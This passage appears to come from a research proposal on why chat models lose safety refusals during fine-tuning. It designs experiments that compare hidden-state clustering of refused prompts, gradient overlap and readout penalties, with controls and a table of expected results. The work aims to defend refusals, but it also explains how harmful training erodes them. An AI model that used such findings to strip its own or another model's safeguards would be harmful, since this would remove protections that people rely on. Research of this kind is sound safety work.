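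To vary collapse, researchers could make three copies of a chat model and briefly train each one before applying the constraint. One copy would learn to draw the states of refused prompts together, another would learn to spread them apart, and the third would get the same number of updates with neither objective. All three would also learn to match the original model's output probabilities, so that they started with similar margins. The researchers would then measure the spread on held-out prompts to check whether it had changed.

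The manipulation has to change how the network computes its final hidden states, not just their coordinates. If we multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix $R$ and multiply the readout by $R^{-1}$, all the logits stay the same, but distances and $V$ can change greatly. If the penalty still uses the original coordinates, fine-tuning proceeds exactly as before, so $V$ alone can't determine protection.

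Training that tightens the class will probably also change gradient overlap, so researchers need to measure both and compare prompts with similar overlap but different spread. If the behaviour still holds on more of these prompts in the tighter copy, tightness has an effect separate from overlap.

The last comparison needs harmful anchors, harmless questions of similar length and wording, and film-review sentences. It also needs a run with the same batches and number of updates but no penalty. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a similar control to separate the effect of replay from changes in the training procedure. The researchers would adjust $\lambda$ so that the different anchors drifted by the same fraction of their typical distance from other prompts, and compare the models at equal task loss.

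| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Tighter classes lose fewer refusals at equal gradient overlap | Collapse |
| Gradient overlap predicts flips, and distance adds nothing | Shared gradients |
| Matched harmless anchors protect as well as harmful ones | A general limit on learning |

Other studies have done parts of this experiment. Springer and colleagues tried to predict which datasets would cause damage, but not which prompts would flip. Hossain and colleagues measured class separation before and after training, with and without a penalty, but did not vary the starting spread. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues came closest to a causal test by deliberately reducing gradient overlap, but they did not apply a readout constraint.

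Each condition needs many random draws of a single anchor. Lu and colleagues' three successful draws are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Twenty successes would lower that limit to 14%. The harmful training examples should also include requests whose gradients overlap little with the anchor's, because the class is most likely to split in those cases.
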